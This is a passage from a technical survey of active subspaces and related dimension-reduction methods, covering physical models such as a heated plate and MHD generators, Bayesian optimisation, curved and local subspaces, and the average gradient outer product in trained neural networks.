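on a square. One can read u as the temperature of an evenly heated plate and a as its conductivity, which varies from place to place. Three edges stay at temperature zero and the fourth is insulated. The output is the average temperature along the insulated edge.

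The logarithm of the conductivity is a sum of 100 fixed patterns, each multiplied by its own standard normal input. The correlation length β sets how quickly the conductivity varies. With β = 1 it varies smoothly across the whole plate, and with β = 0.01 it changes over a hundredth of the plate's width. Constantine and colleagues computed 300 gradients for each β. They got all 100 slopes at a point by solving one additional equation of the same size, so a gradient took about twice as much computation as a run.

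| | β = 1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the second input pattern, relative to the first | 0.098 | 0.995 |
| Second eigenvalue of C, relative to the first | 1×10⁻⁶ | 3×10⁻⁵ |
| Average relative error, 1 direction | 17.8% | 0.79% |
| Average relative error, 2 directions | 14.9% | 0.78% |
| Average relative error, 5 directions | 11.0% | 0.66% |

With β = 0.01, the leading patterns contribute almost equally to the conductivity, so principal component analysis, which uses only the inputs, would discard few of them. But the output varies mostly along one direction, whose weights are spread over many inputs. Using only the one or two inputs with the steepest slopes at the centre point was less accurate for both values of β, and with β = 0.01 the plots of the output against those inputs showed no trend.

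The larger eigenvalue gap comes with the larger error, which seems contradictory. A likely reason is that relative error divides by the size of the output, not by how much it varies. When the conductivity changes rapidly, the changes probably average out, so the temperature hardly varies and even a poor surrogate has a small relative error. In Bilionis and Tripathy's comparison, which measured errors in standard deviations, the rapidly varying case had the larger error.

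Most of the 17.8% error probably comes from the fitted curve, not from the discarded directions. The discarded eigenvalues add up to less than 0.001% of the first, while the curve was fitted to only five runs. Adding a third direction raised the error to 18.8%.

### What physical units guarantee

Dimensional analysis offers a general reason to expect this kind of structure. Suppose the period of a pendulum depends only on its length ℓ, its mass and the strength of gravity g. No combination of these except √(ℓ/g) has the unit of time, so the period must be a constant times √(ℓ/g). Taking logarithms turns the formula into a sum:

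log(period) = constant + ½ log ℓ − ½ log g.

The period is therefore a ridge function of the logarithms of the three inputs, with one direction.

*Many physical laws are ridge functions* (Constantine, del Rosario and Iaccarino, 2016) generalises this. Suppose a law has m inputs whose units are built from k independent base units, such as metres and seconds. By the Buckingham Pi theorem, powers of the inputs can be multiplied to form m − k independent unitless quantities. The output equals a product of powers of the inputs, which supplies the right unit, times some function of those unitless quantities. The logarithm of a product of powers is a weighted sum of logarithms, so the output depends on at most m − k + 1 linear combinations of the logged inputs.

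Glaws, Constantine and colleagues (2018), in *Dimension reduction in MHD power generation models*, applied this to generators that produce electricity by pushing a conducting fluid through a magnetic field. The physics of such fluids, magnetohydrodynamics, involves seven quantities here and four base units, so any output has at most four directions. (At one point the paper has "at least" where its own argument gives an upper limit.)

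They began with a simplified flow between two plates, for which the average velocity has an exact formula. One can rearrange it as

velocity = (p′ℓ²/μ) × h(Ha), with h(Ha) = (Ha·coth(Ha) − 1)/Ha².

Here p′ is the pressure gradient, μ is the viscosity, ℓ is half the distance between the plates, and the Hartmann number Ha measures the strength of the magnetic effect relative to viscosity. Only p′/μ and Ha vary, so the velocity depends on exactly two directions in the logarithms of the inputs. Glaws and colleagues found two nonzero eigenvalues, the first about 1,000 times the second. The first is so large because the velocity depends mainly on p′/μ. For small Ha, h is about 1/3, and it is still 0.316 at the middle of the input ranges with ℓ = 1.

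A three-dimensional simulation of a generator gave similar results for velocity. Each run took 5.3 processor-hours, and Glaws and colleagues sampled 483 gradients. The fifth eigenvalue was 0.00024% of the total, consistent with the limit of four directions, and the summary plot was nearly one-dimensional.

The magnetic field induced by the flow was less simple. One direction described it well in part of the input region, but even two were not enough where viscosity and resistivity were low and the pressure gradient and applied field were high. A designer interested in strong magnetic effects would probably be working under those conditions.

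Dimensional analysis alone reduces the number of directions very little. The simulation had five inputs because the analysts held two of the seven quantities constant, so dimensional analysis guaranteed a reduction only from five directions to four. In general, it removes at most k − 1 directions. That is never more than six, because the international system has seven base units, so a model with 100 inputs could still have 94 active directions. Dimensional analysis removes none from the heated plate model, whose 100 inputs have no units.

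The guarantee also applies only to the logarithms of the inputs. The function x₁x₂ varies along one direction in log x₁ and log x₂ but two in x₁ and x₂. An analyst who works with the raw inputs may therefore miss the single direction, and an input has no logarithm when it is zero or negative. Many physical laws are ridge functions, but that can't explain why a model with 100 inputs would depend on only one direction.

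### Flow past a cylinder

The number of inputs can make a reduction look more impressive than it is. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying sensitivity-dominant parameters via active subspaces in reduced-order modeling of fluid dynamics*, studied a fluid flowing past a cylinder and shedding vortices at regular intervals. They ran a principal component analysis on 1,000 snapshots of one simulation and described each snapshot by 150 coefficients. They then trained a neural network to predict drag and lift from these coefficients and used the network's gradients to estimate C.

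A cubic polynomial in two directions reproduced 99.96% of the variance in drag and 99.998% of the variance in lift on the last fifth of the snapshots. Ranking the coefficients by energy would not have identified the most important ones. The third coefficient accounted for about 85% of the activity scores for drag, and the second for about 96% of those for lift, while the first mattered little for either.

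This is an easy test, however. Six coefficients contain 99% of the flow's energy, so most of the 150 inputs barely change. The flow is also periodic, so later snapshots largely repeat earlier ones, and all lie close to a single closed loop in the space of coefficients.

The loop makes the directions uncertain. On the circle a₁² + a₂² = 1, for example, the functions a₁² and 1 − a₂² are equal. But the gradient of the first always points along a₁ and the gradient of the second along a₂, so their active directions are perpendicular. Data from the loop can't determine which function is correct. The slopes that Yang and colleagues report therefore depend partly on how the network behaves at flows the simulation never produced, and high accuracy on the snapshots doesn't confirm the ranking of the coefficients.

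### Devices with 25 and 188 shape parameters

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *An Iterative Active Subspace Approach for Model Order Reduction of Parametric Systems*, found that a single small subspace was not enough for two microscopic mechanical devices, an actuator with 25 shape parameters and an accelerometer with 188. The output was the displacement of every point in each device, and they wanted to replace thousands of equations with a small system that gives nearly the same answer.

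When they kept few directions, the error fell quickly as they enlarged the reduced system, but soon stopped falling. The remaining error came from the discarded directions, which no amount of further fitting could recover. Keeping more directions lowered this limit but required a much larger system. Wang and colleagues therefore combined several subspaces:

1. Find an active subspace and build a small model on it.
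2. Subtract this model's prediction from the true output, and find the active subspace of the remaining error.
3. Keep only the parts of the new directions at right angles to the earlier ones, build another small model on them, and add it to the first.
4. Repeat until the error is small enough.

The actuator took five rounds to reach an error of about 5%, and the accelerometer took 13 to reach 4.3%. These errors are relative to how much the displacement differs from that of the standard design, which is a strict measure. A single subspace could match the accelerometer's 4.3% only with a reduced system of 300 equations. Solving the 13 small systems one after another took about as much work as solving one system of 60 equations.

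The result is a sum of functions, each with its own set of directions, much like in Friedman and Stuetzle's method. It computes displacements faster (0.10 seconds instead of 1.45 for the accelerometer), but no single summary plot can show how the device behaves. Part of the difficulty may come from predicting the whole displacement field, since the displacement of one chosen point could depend on fewer directions.

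| Model | Inputs | Sampling | Eigenvalues | Directions kept | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar cell | 5 | 6,000 runs | First nearly 10 times the second | 1 | Not reported |
| Heated plate, β = 1 | 100 | 300 gradients | Second is 10⁻⁶ of the first | 1 | 17.8% relative |
| Heated plate, β = 0.01 | 100 | 300 gradients | Second is 3×10⁻⁵ of the first | 1 | 0.79% relative |
| Generator, velocity | 5 | 483 gradients | Fifth is 0.00024% of the total | 1 | Not reported |
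| Cylinder, drag | 150 | 1,000 snapshots | Large gaps among the first few | 2 | 0.04% of variance |
| Actuator | 25 | 50 gradient samples | Not reported | 5 subspaces | About 5% |
| Accelerometer | 188 | 120 gradient samples | Not reported | 13 subspaces | 4.3% |

### Which models get published

These cases weren't chosen at random, so they can't show how common active subspaces are. Constantine and colleagues reported rapidly falling eigenvalues in many high-dimensional applications, but said that most of these resembled the heated plate, where a series of random coefficients described an uncertain quantity that varied over space. Repeated success with that type of problem is weak evidence about other types. Constantine and colleagues also noted that functions without falling eigenvalues are easy to construct, and a later section covers some of them.

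Selection can also bias the evidence in the other direction. Wang and colleagues wrote that the standard method often fails to be both accurate and compact on real problems with many parameters. But they were introducing a method for such problems, so they had reason to choose devices on which the standard one struggles. A fair estimate would need a set of models chosen before anyone computed their eigenvalues.

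### Models without a gap

Systems biology models describe networks of chemical reactions in cells, and often have dozens of unknown rate constants. In *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models*, Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues (2007) measured how the predicted concentrations in 17 published models respond to small changes in the logarithms of the parameters. In every model, the eigenvalues of the resulting matrix were spread roughly evenly, on a logarithmic scale, over many orders of magnitude. Researchers call such models "sloppy" because large changes along many parameter combinations hardly affect the predictions.

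A sloppy spectrum falls quickly but has no gap. Suppose C has 20 eigenvalues spaced evenly on a log scale over six orders of magnitude, so that each is about 48% of the one before. The first two directions leave 23% of the mean squared slope unexplained, which is too much for a reliable summary plot. The first seven leave 0.6%, which may be good enough for a surrogate.

But the seven-dimensional subspace is hard to estimate, because the seventh and eighth eigenvalues differ by only 0.7% of the first. An error in C of 0.1% of the first eigenvalue could move the subspace by a distance of up to 0.6, where 1 is the maximum, according to Constantine and Gleich's bound. The analyst could predict the output well but would have little reason to interpret the particular directions.

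The comparison with active subspaces is inexact because Gutenkunst and colleagues analysed many outputs at one parameter setting, whereas C usually describes one output averaged over many settings. At a single setting, one output has one gradient, so C has only one nonzero eigenvalue. A sloppy model might still have a clear active direction for a particular concentration at a particular time. The 17 spectra do show that eigenvalues can decline fast without a natural cutoff.

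### Optimising without a subspace

Bayesian optimisation provides indirect evidence about whether few directions matter. It searches for the best input values for a function that is slow to evaluate, by fitting a Gaussian process to the runs so far and using the fit to choose the next run. For many years, researchers expected the method to fail with more than a few tens of input variables unless the function had some special structure.

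*Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via Random Embeddings* (Wang, Zoghi and colleagues, 2013) introduced REMBO, which assumes that the function depends on only a few directions and searches a random subspace with at least that many dimensions. If f(x) = g(Aᵀx) and the columns of B span the random subspace, then a step within it changes the active variables by AᵀB times the step. With probability 1, such steps can reach every value of the active variables, so the subspace contains a point as good as the best one in the full space. That point may lie outside the permitted ranges, which is a problem in practice.

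Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi (2024), in *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions*, found that ordinary Bayesian optimisation doesn't need this assumption. They changed only the prior on the length scale, the distance over which the Gaussian process's outputs tend to stay similar, so that the length scale grows with the square root of the number of inputs. With this change, ordinary Bayesian optimisation beat specialised methods on several standard real-world tasks.

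The reason is that random points are farther apart in higher dimensions. In an m-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, the average squared distance between two random points is m/6. With 100 inputs, a standard kernel and a length scale of 1, outputs at two points this far apart have a correlation of exp(−16.7/2), or about 0.0002, so one run gives almost no information about another. With a length scale of √100 = 10, the correlation is 0.92, the same as for one input with a length scale of 1.

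Papenmeier, Poloczek and Nardi (2025) followed this up in *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*. They traced many earlier failures to poor starting values for the length scales, which left the fitting procedure with almost no gradient to follow. Choosing the length scales by maximum likelihood was enough to match the best methods. Methods that never looked for active directions did as well as REMBO or better, so REMBO's successes are weak evidence that the functions it optimised had few active directions.

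These results don't show that active directions are absent, though. An optimiser only has to find one good point, which doesn't require describing the function everywhere. A long length scale also favours functions with a dominant direction. For a function drawn from the Gaussian process above, with 100 inputs and a length scale of 10, the slopes at two random points have a correlation of about 0.92. The gradient therefore points in nearly the same direction everywhere, and the leading eigenvalue of C accounts for about 92% or more of the mean squared slope. The plain method doesn't search for an active direction, but its prior favours functions that are close to linear over the permitted ranges, which have one.

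## What can be done when no linear subspace fits?

The squared distance from the origin, f(x) = ‖x‖², the first section's example, depends on one curved coordinate but on no small set of linear ones. Suppose each of its m inputs is uniform between −1 and 1. The gradient is 2x, so C is diagonal and all m eigenvalues equal 4E[xᵢ²] = 4/3. Because the eigenvalues are equal, there is no active subspace. With 100 inputs, each input contributes 1% of the variance, so reproducing 95% of it takes 95 of the original axes.

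The effective dimension is therefore high if we count only linear combinations of the inputs, as Zahm and colleagues do, but it is 1 if we also allow curved coordinates. A function that depends on only a few curved coordinates may have no low-dimensional active subspace.

The second sense needs a restriction, because any function f depends on a single curved coordinate, f itself. A curved coordinate is useful only if it is easier to find or describe than the model. This holds for the squared distance, since squaring the inputs first turns the model into a plain sum with one active direction. An analyst who can guess such a transformation, as with the logarithms in dimensional analysis, can keep using the linear method. The methods below are for models where nobody can guess one.

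### Following the gradient along a curve

*Active Manifolds* (Bridges, Gruber and colleagues, 2019) replaces the subspace with a curve that follows the gradient. It assigns each input off the curve to a point on it by moving along the input's level set, the set of inputs with the same output.

1. Scale the inputs to run from −1 to 1, and compute f and its gradient on a grid of points.
2. From a starting point, take a short step along the gradient of the nearest grid point. Repeat until the next step would leave the cube or come close to an earlier one. Then return to the start and step downhill in the same way.
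3. Number the points along the curve from 0 to 1, and fit a smooth increasing function to their outputs.
4. For a new input p, draw the vector from p to the closest point on the curve. Remove the part of it that lies along the gradient at p, and take a short step along the rest. Such a step hardly changes the output.
5. Repeat step 4 until the path reaches the curve, and read off the fitted output there.

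The output always rises along the curve, so a connected level set that meets the curve does so at exactly one point.

For the squared distance with two inputs, a curve started at (0.5, 0) runs along the first axis from the origin to (1, 0). The input (0.36, 0.48) is 0.6 from the origin, so its path follows a circle to (0.6, 0), where the output is 0.36. The input (0.9, 0.9) lies on a circle that leaves the square, so the method gives no estimate for it. Only circles with a radius of at most 1 stay inside the square, and together they cover 78.5% of its area. Bridges and colleagues obtained estimates for 77% of their test points.

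They compared the method with a one-dimensional active subspace on three functions of two inputs, using 8,000 grid points for training and 2,000 for testing. The last column is calculated from the formulas.

| Function | Mean absolute error, active manifold | Test points with an estimate | Mean absolute error, active subspace | Error from always predicting the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exp(x₂ − x₁²) | 0.0067 | 86.7% | 0.585 | At most 0.57 |
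| x₁² + x₂² | 0.0158 | 77% | 0.395 | 0.35 |
| x₁³ + x₂³ + 0.2x₁ + 0.6x₂ | 0.0106 | 92.9% | 0.982 | At most 0.86 |

The active subspace did worse than a constant on all three functions. A properly fitted curve should never do noticeably worse than a constant, because it could be flat, so something probably went wrong in the comparison. An earlier report by Bridges, Felder and Hoff (2016), *Dimension Reduction Using Active Manifolds*, gives much smaller active subspace errors for the first and third functions, 0.149 and 0.205. The active manifold errors there were 0.026 and 0.074, smaller by factors of about six and three rather than ninety. On the five-input solar cell model the errors were 0.0415 and 0.283, in unstated units.

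The low errors are also unimpressive for the amount of data. The grid points are 0.02 apart. For x₁² + x₂², linear extrapolation from the nearest grid point, using the gradient stored there, gives an error of about 0.0004. This is about 40 times smaller than the active manifold's error, and the extrapolation works over the whole square. With five inputs, Bridges and colleagues used a grid of 14⁵ points, or about 540,000, for one analysis. The active manifold method also accepts scattered samples, but each step uses the nearest stored gradient, so every part of every path needs a sample nearby. That is hard to achieve with 100 inputs, where a reduction would be most useful.

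The curve's main advantage is that it shows how the influence of each input changes. Bridges and colleagues plotted the slope for each input along a curve through the data from the magnetohydrodynamic generator. For the induced magnetic field, viscosity and the applied field had equal influence at the start of the curve. Further along, viscosity mattered more and the applied field less, a change that an activity score would have averaged out.

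But such a plot describes only one curve, which depends on the starting point. For the squared distance, the slope in x₂ is zero everywhere on the curve along the first axis, so a reader would conclude that x₂ is irrelevant, while a curve along the diagonal gives both inputs equal influence. Bridges and colleagues based each sensitivity plot on a single random start. They also report that the procedure can get stuck where the gradient is zero, and that it was about ten times slower than the active subspace method even with two inputs.

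Unlike an active direction, a position on a curve has no fixed list of weights to inspect. Finding the position takes a long sequence of steps, each of which depends on the local gradient.

### Training a curved map

A trained map from inputs to coordinates would make the walk unnecessary. Suppose f(x) = g(φ(x)), where φ turns the m inputs into n curved coordinates. By the chain rule, the gradient of f at x is a linear combination of the gradients of the n coordinates at x. An analyst can therefore train φ by minimising the mean squared length of the part of ∇f that lies outside the span of those coordinate gradients.

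The active subspace method is the linear case, φ(x) = W₁ᵀx. The coordinates then have the same gradients everywhere, and the quantity to minimise is the sum of the discarded eigenvalues. For the squared distance, the single nonlinear coordinate ‖x‖² reduces the quantity to minimise to zero, because its gradient is parallel to ∇f at every point.

*Nonlinear dimension reduction for surrogate modeling using gradient information* (2021) belongs to this gradient-based work. Bridges and colleagues also describe a method by Guannan Zhang and Jacob Hinkle, who trained a residual network, a standard type of deep network, to map the inputs to fewer coordinates while reproducing both the function and its gradient. With this method, the analyst can choose the number of coordinates, whereas an active manifold always has one. Despite their name, deep active subspaces learn a linear projection, and only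 the profile is curved.

A flexible enough map φ can satisfy the training criterion without simplifying anything. Setting φ = f brings the unexplained part of the gradient to zero with one coordinate, but the analyst has then only trained a second black box to imitate the first. A trained reduction to one or two coordinates is therefore weak evidence of simple structure unless φ comes from a restricted family. Even a coordinate from a modest family is harder to interpret than a direction. With 100 inputs, a direction has 100 weights, while a general quadratic coordinate has 5,150 coefficients. A deep network has many more, and none of them is the weight of a particular input.

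Curved coordinates are also less well defined than linear ones. In the linear case, an analyst can swap the directions only for others that span the same space. In the curved case, an analyst can replace ‖x‖² with its cube or its exponential, and can mix two coordinates in any reversible way. A name given to one coordinate may therefore no longer fit after retraining.

### Splitting the input space

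Another option is to use different linear directions in different regions. For the squared distance in two dimensions, the quadrant where both inputs are positive has a gradient matrix with 4/3 on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere. Its eigenvalues are 7/3 and 1/3, so there is now a gap, and the active direction is (1, 1). The sum x₁ + x₂ explains about 94% of the variance in that quadrant. Using one direction per quadrant therefore explains far more of the variance than using a single axis for the whole square, which explains 50%.

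However, the number of regions can become unmanageable. The same method with 100 inputs would need 2¹⁰⁰ regions, or about 10³⁰. Splitting is practical only if a few regions are enough and the analyst can find them.

Xiong, Cai and Li (2021), in *Clustered active-subspace based local Gaussian Process emulator*, look for them by comparing gradients. They define the distance between two inputs as

1 − |cos θ|,

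where θ is the angle between the gradients at the two inputs. It is 0 if the gradients are parallel, even if they point in opposite ways, and 1 if they are at right angles. An optional second term adds the ordinary distance between the inputs. The procedure repeatedly merges the closest groups of samples, computes a separate C for each final cluster, and fits a Gaussian process to the active variables there. A new input has no known gradient, so a classifier trained on the clustered samples assigns it to a cluster from its position alone. Cross-validation, which tests the fit on samples left out of it, sets the number of clusters.

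Each test used 1,000 training samples. Each error below is the sum of squared errors divided by the sum of squared outputs, and is the best result among the settings tried.

| Test function | Inputs | Clustered | One active subspace | No reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four formulas in four regions | 50 | 20.3% | 80.5% | 67.5% |
| Three smooth bumps | 50 | 23.6% | 36.5% | 95.8% |
| Heated plate that switches between four regimes | 100 | 20.1% | 41.0% | 41.0% |
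| Same plate, rapidly varying conductivity | 100 | 12.6% | 12.4% | 15.4% |

In the first test, the single active subspace performed worse than no reduction, although it correctly identified all seven directions that appear in the four formulas. The signs of x₁ and x₂ decide which formula applies, but neither input appears in the formulas themselves. The gradient with respect to both is therefore zero except at the jumps between regions, so C gives them no weight. Without x₁ and x₂, the best possible prediction is the average of the four formulas, which has an error of 75%. Clustering works because the classifier still receives x₁ and x₂, so the gain comes as much from restoring these two inputs as from using local directions.

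The heated plate also switches between regimes according to the signs of x₁ and x₂, because Xiong and colleagues built the switch into the equation. The smooth bumps are better evidence that clustering can help without jumps, though the result still depended on the choice of clusters. With four clusters, the error was 36.6% at best, no better than with one active subspace.

In *A local approach to parameter space reduction for regression and classification tasks*, Romor, Tezzele and Rozza (2022) start from the global active subspace instead. They measure the distance between two inputs after multiplying their separation along each eigenvector by its eigenvalue. Differences along steep directions therefore count more than differences along flat ones, so the clusters form slabs that cut across the active direction. Their top-down variant starts with all samples in one cluster, tries several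 ways of splitting it, keeps the split that gives the best predictions on held-out samples, and repeats the process on the resulting clusters. It can also use more directions in some clusters than in others.

For x₁⁴ − x₂⁴ on the unit square, one global direction explained 78% of the variance. Two clusters, each with its own direction, raised this to about 96%, and three raised it to about 97%. Allowing the middle cluster two directions made the fit essentially perfect, but the function has only two inputs, so this no longer reduced the dimension in that cluster. A more realistic test used an eight-input formula for Ebola's reproduction number, which already has a good one-dimensional active subspace. Local directions raised the explained share of the variance by over 10%, to above 90%. Clusters based on ordinary distance helped less, and did not reliably help when there were four or nine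 of them.

The eigenvalue-weighted distance has no advantage over ordinary distance when the eigenvalues are equal. Romor and colleagues confirmed this with cos(‖x‖²), for which ordinary distance gave better clusters on average. Local directions still predicted this function much better than a global direction did.

They also used local gradients to classify inputs by how many directions matter near them. Their test function has six inputs and equals x₁² in one region, x₁² + x₂² in another, and sums of three and four squares in the remaining two. For each sample, they counted the directions needed to account for the gradients at neighbouring samples, then trained a neural network to predict this count from the inputs. With 100 training samples, the network predicted the count correctly for more than 80% of new inputs. An analyst could use such a map to see where a single direction can be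 trusted, which the global eigenvalues don't show.

Splitting the input space into more regions can increase the approximation error, as Romor and colleagues prove with a counterexample. This can happen even though splitting can't raise the total mean squared slope along the discarded directions, since each region may choose its own best directions. Their function rises steadily with x₁ except in a narrow middle strip, where it has a tiny, fast ripple along x₂. The local analysis of the strip selects x₂ because the ripple is steep. But the outputs in the strip average zero at every value of x₂, so the local approximation predicts zero throughout the strip. The global direction, x₁, does slightly better. Each split also leaves fewer samples per region, which makes the local directions less certain.

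Each local direction still has one weight per input, which a reader can inspect, but there are more weights in total. Four clusters with two directions each and 50 inputs give 400 weights. The reader also needs to know where each set of directions applies, and the classifier that decides this may be hard to interpret. Two almost identical points on either side of a boundary between clusters can get quite different explanations.

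### Models with several outputs

A linear subspace may also fail to fit because the model has several outputs that depend on different directions. If a model returns the pair (x₁, x₂), each output has one active direction and the pair has two. With equal weight on both outputs, the two eigenvalues are equal, as they were for the squared distance.

The weighted sum of C matrices that Zahm and colleagues use for several outputs is a special case of the matrix

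H = E[JᵀRJ],

where J is the Jacobian and R defines the squared size of an error vector e as eᵀRe. A diagonal R gives the weighted sum. For standard normal inputs, keeping the n leading eigenvectors of H and using the best g gives

E[(f − g)ᵀR(f − g)] ≤ λₙ₊₁ + … + λₘ.

For diagonal R, one can prove this by applying the single-output bound to each output with the same directions and taking the weighted sum of the results. If the inputs are normal with covariance matrix Σ, the eigenvalues come from Hv = λΣ⁻¹v instead, so a direction counts for more if the inputs vary a lot along it.

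Whether a reduction exists can depend on the choice of outputs. Zahm and colleagues solved a diffusion equation with 3,252 inputs, one for the conductivity of each small element of a square. When the output was the entire solution, the eigenvalues of H were nearly flat, and the directions were no better than those from principal component analysis of the inputs. When the output was the solution in a central part of the square, 150 directions were enough to reach an error of 10⁻⁴, compared with 300 for principal component analysis. The error fell fastest when the outputs were the solution at only two points. The directions also depended on the weights in R. Giving one point ten times the weight of the other concentrated the leading directions around that point.

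Having more outputs makes the directions easier to estimate, because each sampled Jacobian contributes one gradient per output. About 30 Jacobians were enough for the two larger outputs, compared with at least 400 for the two points.

*Shared active subspace for multivariate vector-valued functions* (Musayeva and Binois, 2024) compares several ways of finding one set of directions for all outputs. Some combine the gradients at each input into a single vector before computing a matrix. Others compute a C for each output and then combine the matrices, either by adding them or by finding approximate eigenvectors shared by all of them. The paper tests these methods on a synthetic function and four design problems, including a car body with 7 inputs and 11 outputs. Combining the matrices was more accurate than combining the gradients, and adding them was usually enough.

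If two outputs are x₁ and −x₁, their average gradient is zero, so averaging gradients loses the only active direction, whereas summing their C matrices keeps it. Averaging also lost information on the synthetic function, which has three inputs and two standardised outputs. With two directions, the outputs' root mean squared errors added up to 0.317 for summed matrices and 0.765 for averaged gradients. All five problems had fewer than ten inputs, so they don't show whether summing the matrices works as well for large models.

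A shared subspace gives the reader one list of weights per direction for the whole model, but it can describe some outputs much better than others. With a single direction from the summed matrices, the errors on the synthetic function were 0.281 for one output and 0.756 for the other, where always predicting the mean would give 1. Summing the matrices also gives more weight to outputs with large slopes, so the result depends on the outputs' units unless the analyst standardises the outputs, as Musayeva and Binois did.

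Grouping the outputs avoids part of this compromise. Romor and colleagues studied the lift of an aircraft wing profile with ten shape parameters, recorded at 1,994 points in time. One local direction was enough for the first half of the record, but the second half needed more. Treating the halves separately lowered the average number of directions at every level of accuracy they tried. They saw the same gain for a diffusion equation with ten inputs when they divided its roughly 1,700 outputs into six groups and, for each group, divided the input space into four clusters. This produced 24 sets of directions, more than the number of inputs.

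## Do trained neural networks depend on few directions of their input?

The software that trains a neural network can also compute the slope of its output with respect to every input, so an analyst can apply the active subspace method to a network directly. Machine-learning researchers use the same gradient matrix C under another name, the average gradient outer product (AGOP):

AGOP = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ.

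Here f is a trained predictor, and its training examples x₁, …, xₙ replace the random draws from ρ. If f has several outputs, such as one score per class, researchers compute a matrix for each output and add the matrices.

The slopes are those of the predictor, which may differ from those of the process that produced the data. Beaglehole, Súkeník and colleagues (2024), in *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse*, note that the matrices for the predictor and the process can become similar with surprisingly few samples. But a predictor that has learned the wrong thing also has the wrong directions, and an analyst needs to see those directions to explain the predictor.

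### An early count of active directions

Each layer of a network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, W, and usually applies a fixed function to every resulting number. The most common function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. The results, called the layer's activations, are the input to the next layer. The part of the network after a given layer is a function of that layer's activations, so it has its own gradient matrix.

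In *Active Subspace of Neural Networks*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2019) computed this matrix inside VGG-19, an image classifier, using CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They took the gradient of the loss, the error that training reduces, and counted how many of the largest eigenvalues made up 95% of the total. They called this the number of "active neurons", although each one is a direction that can mix many neurons. The count was a few dozen in layers with thousands of neurons.

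They then built a smaller network, ASNet, which keeps the early layers, projects their activations onto the active directions and replaces all the later layers with a polynomial. ASNet had up to 24 times fewer parameters and needed up to 7.3 times fewer arithmetic operations than the original. They also found that adding one fixed pattern to every image could change many of the classifications.

Some of this reduction is inevitable near the output. If a linear layer turns thousands of activations into ten class scores, the gradients of those scores span at most ten directions. The gradient of the loss is also nearly zero for images that the network classifies correctly and confidently, so the count mainly describes images that it misclassifies or classifies with little confidence. Later work has replaced the count with analyses of the outputs' gradients and of how the resulting directions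 relate to the network's weights.

### The neural feature ansatz

An ansatz is an educated guess about the form of an answer. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, who mention active subspaces as a parallel line of research, proposed that in every layer of a trained network

WᵀW ∝ AGOP with respect to the layer's input.

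For a unit vector v, vᵀWᵀWv is the squared length of Wv, so WᵀW describes how much the layer amplifies each direction of its input. The AGOP describes how strongly the final output responds to each direction. According to the ansatz, the layer amplifies directions in proportion to their effect on the output.

Part of this is true of any network. Write the network as f(x) = g(Wx). By the chain rule,

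AGOP = WᵀKW,

where K is the gradient matrix of g with respect to Wx. Any direction that W sends to zero is therefore inactive, whether or not anyone has trained the network. The two matrices are exactly proportional when g is equally steep, on average, along every direction that W can produce. The ansatz therefore makes a claim about the later layers as well as about W.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained networks on 121 tabular classification tasks and six image tasks, and compared the entries of the two matrices.

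| Trained network | Layers compared | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 121 tabular tasks, five hidden layers of 1,024 units | Each layer | Median above 0.85 |
| Four tasks on photographs of faces | First | 0.970 to 0.998 |
| "Rosy cheeks" in faces, 64 units per layer | Second to fifth | Above 0.78 |
| Images that combine a digit with a photograph | First | 0.850 |

These high correlations are partly due to how the researchers set up the comparison. In the tabular tests they started the first layer's weights near zero, and they subtracted the initial weights before computing WᵀW. A high correlation can also hide differences in the weaker directions. Two matrices with diagonals (1, 0) and (1, 0.2) and zeros elsewhere have a correlation of 0.98, though the second direction matters in only one of them. A match between the matrices also doesn't mean that the network depends on few directions, since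 two matrices can match perfectly when each has a hundred equal eigenvalues.

Other experiments in the same study give more direct evidence of simple structure. On several tasks with faces, Radhakrishnan and colleagues kept only the 2% of input values with the largest diagonal entries in WᵀW, or 553 out of 27,648. Networks retrained on these values alone were more accurate than the originals. This is sparsity, or dependence on few input values, which is a stronger property than dependence on few directions.

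They also used the AGOP to find a fault in a network that classified whether people in photographs were wearing lipstick. The network was 90.8% accurate, but the diagonal of its AGOP was largest around the eyes. Replacing everyone's lips with those of one person lowered the accuracy by only 3.7 percentage points, while replacing the eyes lowered it by 27.2. These replacements test the explanation on the network itself, which a correlation between two matrices doesn't do.

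### A kernel machine that learns the same features

If the AGOP captures what a network learns, a model with no layers should be able to learn the same features from it. Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested this with a kernel machine, which predicts the output at a new input from a weighted sum of its similarities to the training inputs. Fitting the weights only requires solving a system of linear equations. An ordinary kernel machine treats all directions alike when it measures similarity, so it can't learn that some matter more than others. Their Recursive Feature Machine (RFM) corrects this by repeating two steps, starting with M equal to the identity matrix:

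1. Fit a kernel machine in which the similarity of x and z falls with the distance √((x − z)ᵀM(x − z)).
2. Compute the AGOP of the fitted predictor, and use it as the new M.

For example, if M has diagonal entries 1 and 0.01, a difference of 10 in x₂ counts the same as a difference of 1 in x₁. The next fit varies less with x₂. Later versions raise the AGOP to a power such as ½, usually stop within ten rounds, and keep the model from the round with the best predictions on held-out data.

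On 12 face-classification tasks, the leading eigenvector of M had a correlation above 0.99 with the leading eigenvector of WᵀW in the first layer of a trained network. RFM has no hidden layers and doesn't use backpropagation, so neural networks aren't the only models that can learn these features. But the result doesn't show that networks learn by the same steps as RFM, and it covers only the first layer.

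RFM also reproduced grokking, in which a model fits its training data long before it predicts new data well. Radhakrishnan and colleagues added a small star to photographs of aeroplanes and trucks, and the star's colour indicated the class. The kernel machine classified every training image correctly from the start, but its accuracy on new images rose from 55.8% to 100% as M increasingly concentrated on the star.

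On the 121 tabular tasks, RFM averaged 85.4% accuracy and neural networks averaged 79.4%. The same kernel without reweighting reached 83.8%, so most of RFM's advantage came from the kernel. Neural networks still seem to do better on some problems. *K-Inverse-RFM* (2026) modifies RFM to close a gap with neural networks on mathematical tasks with corrupted data.

### Reading features off tabular models

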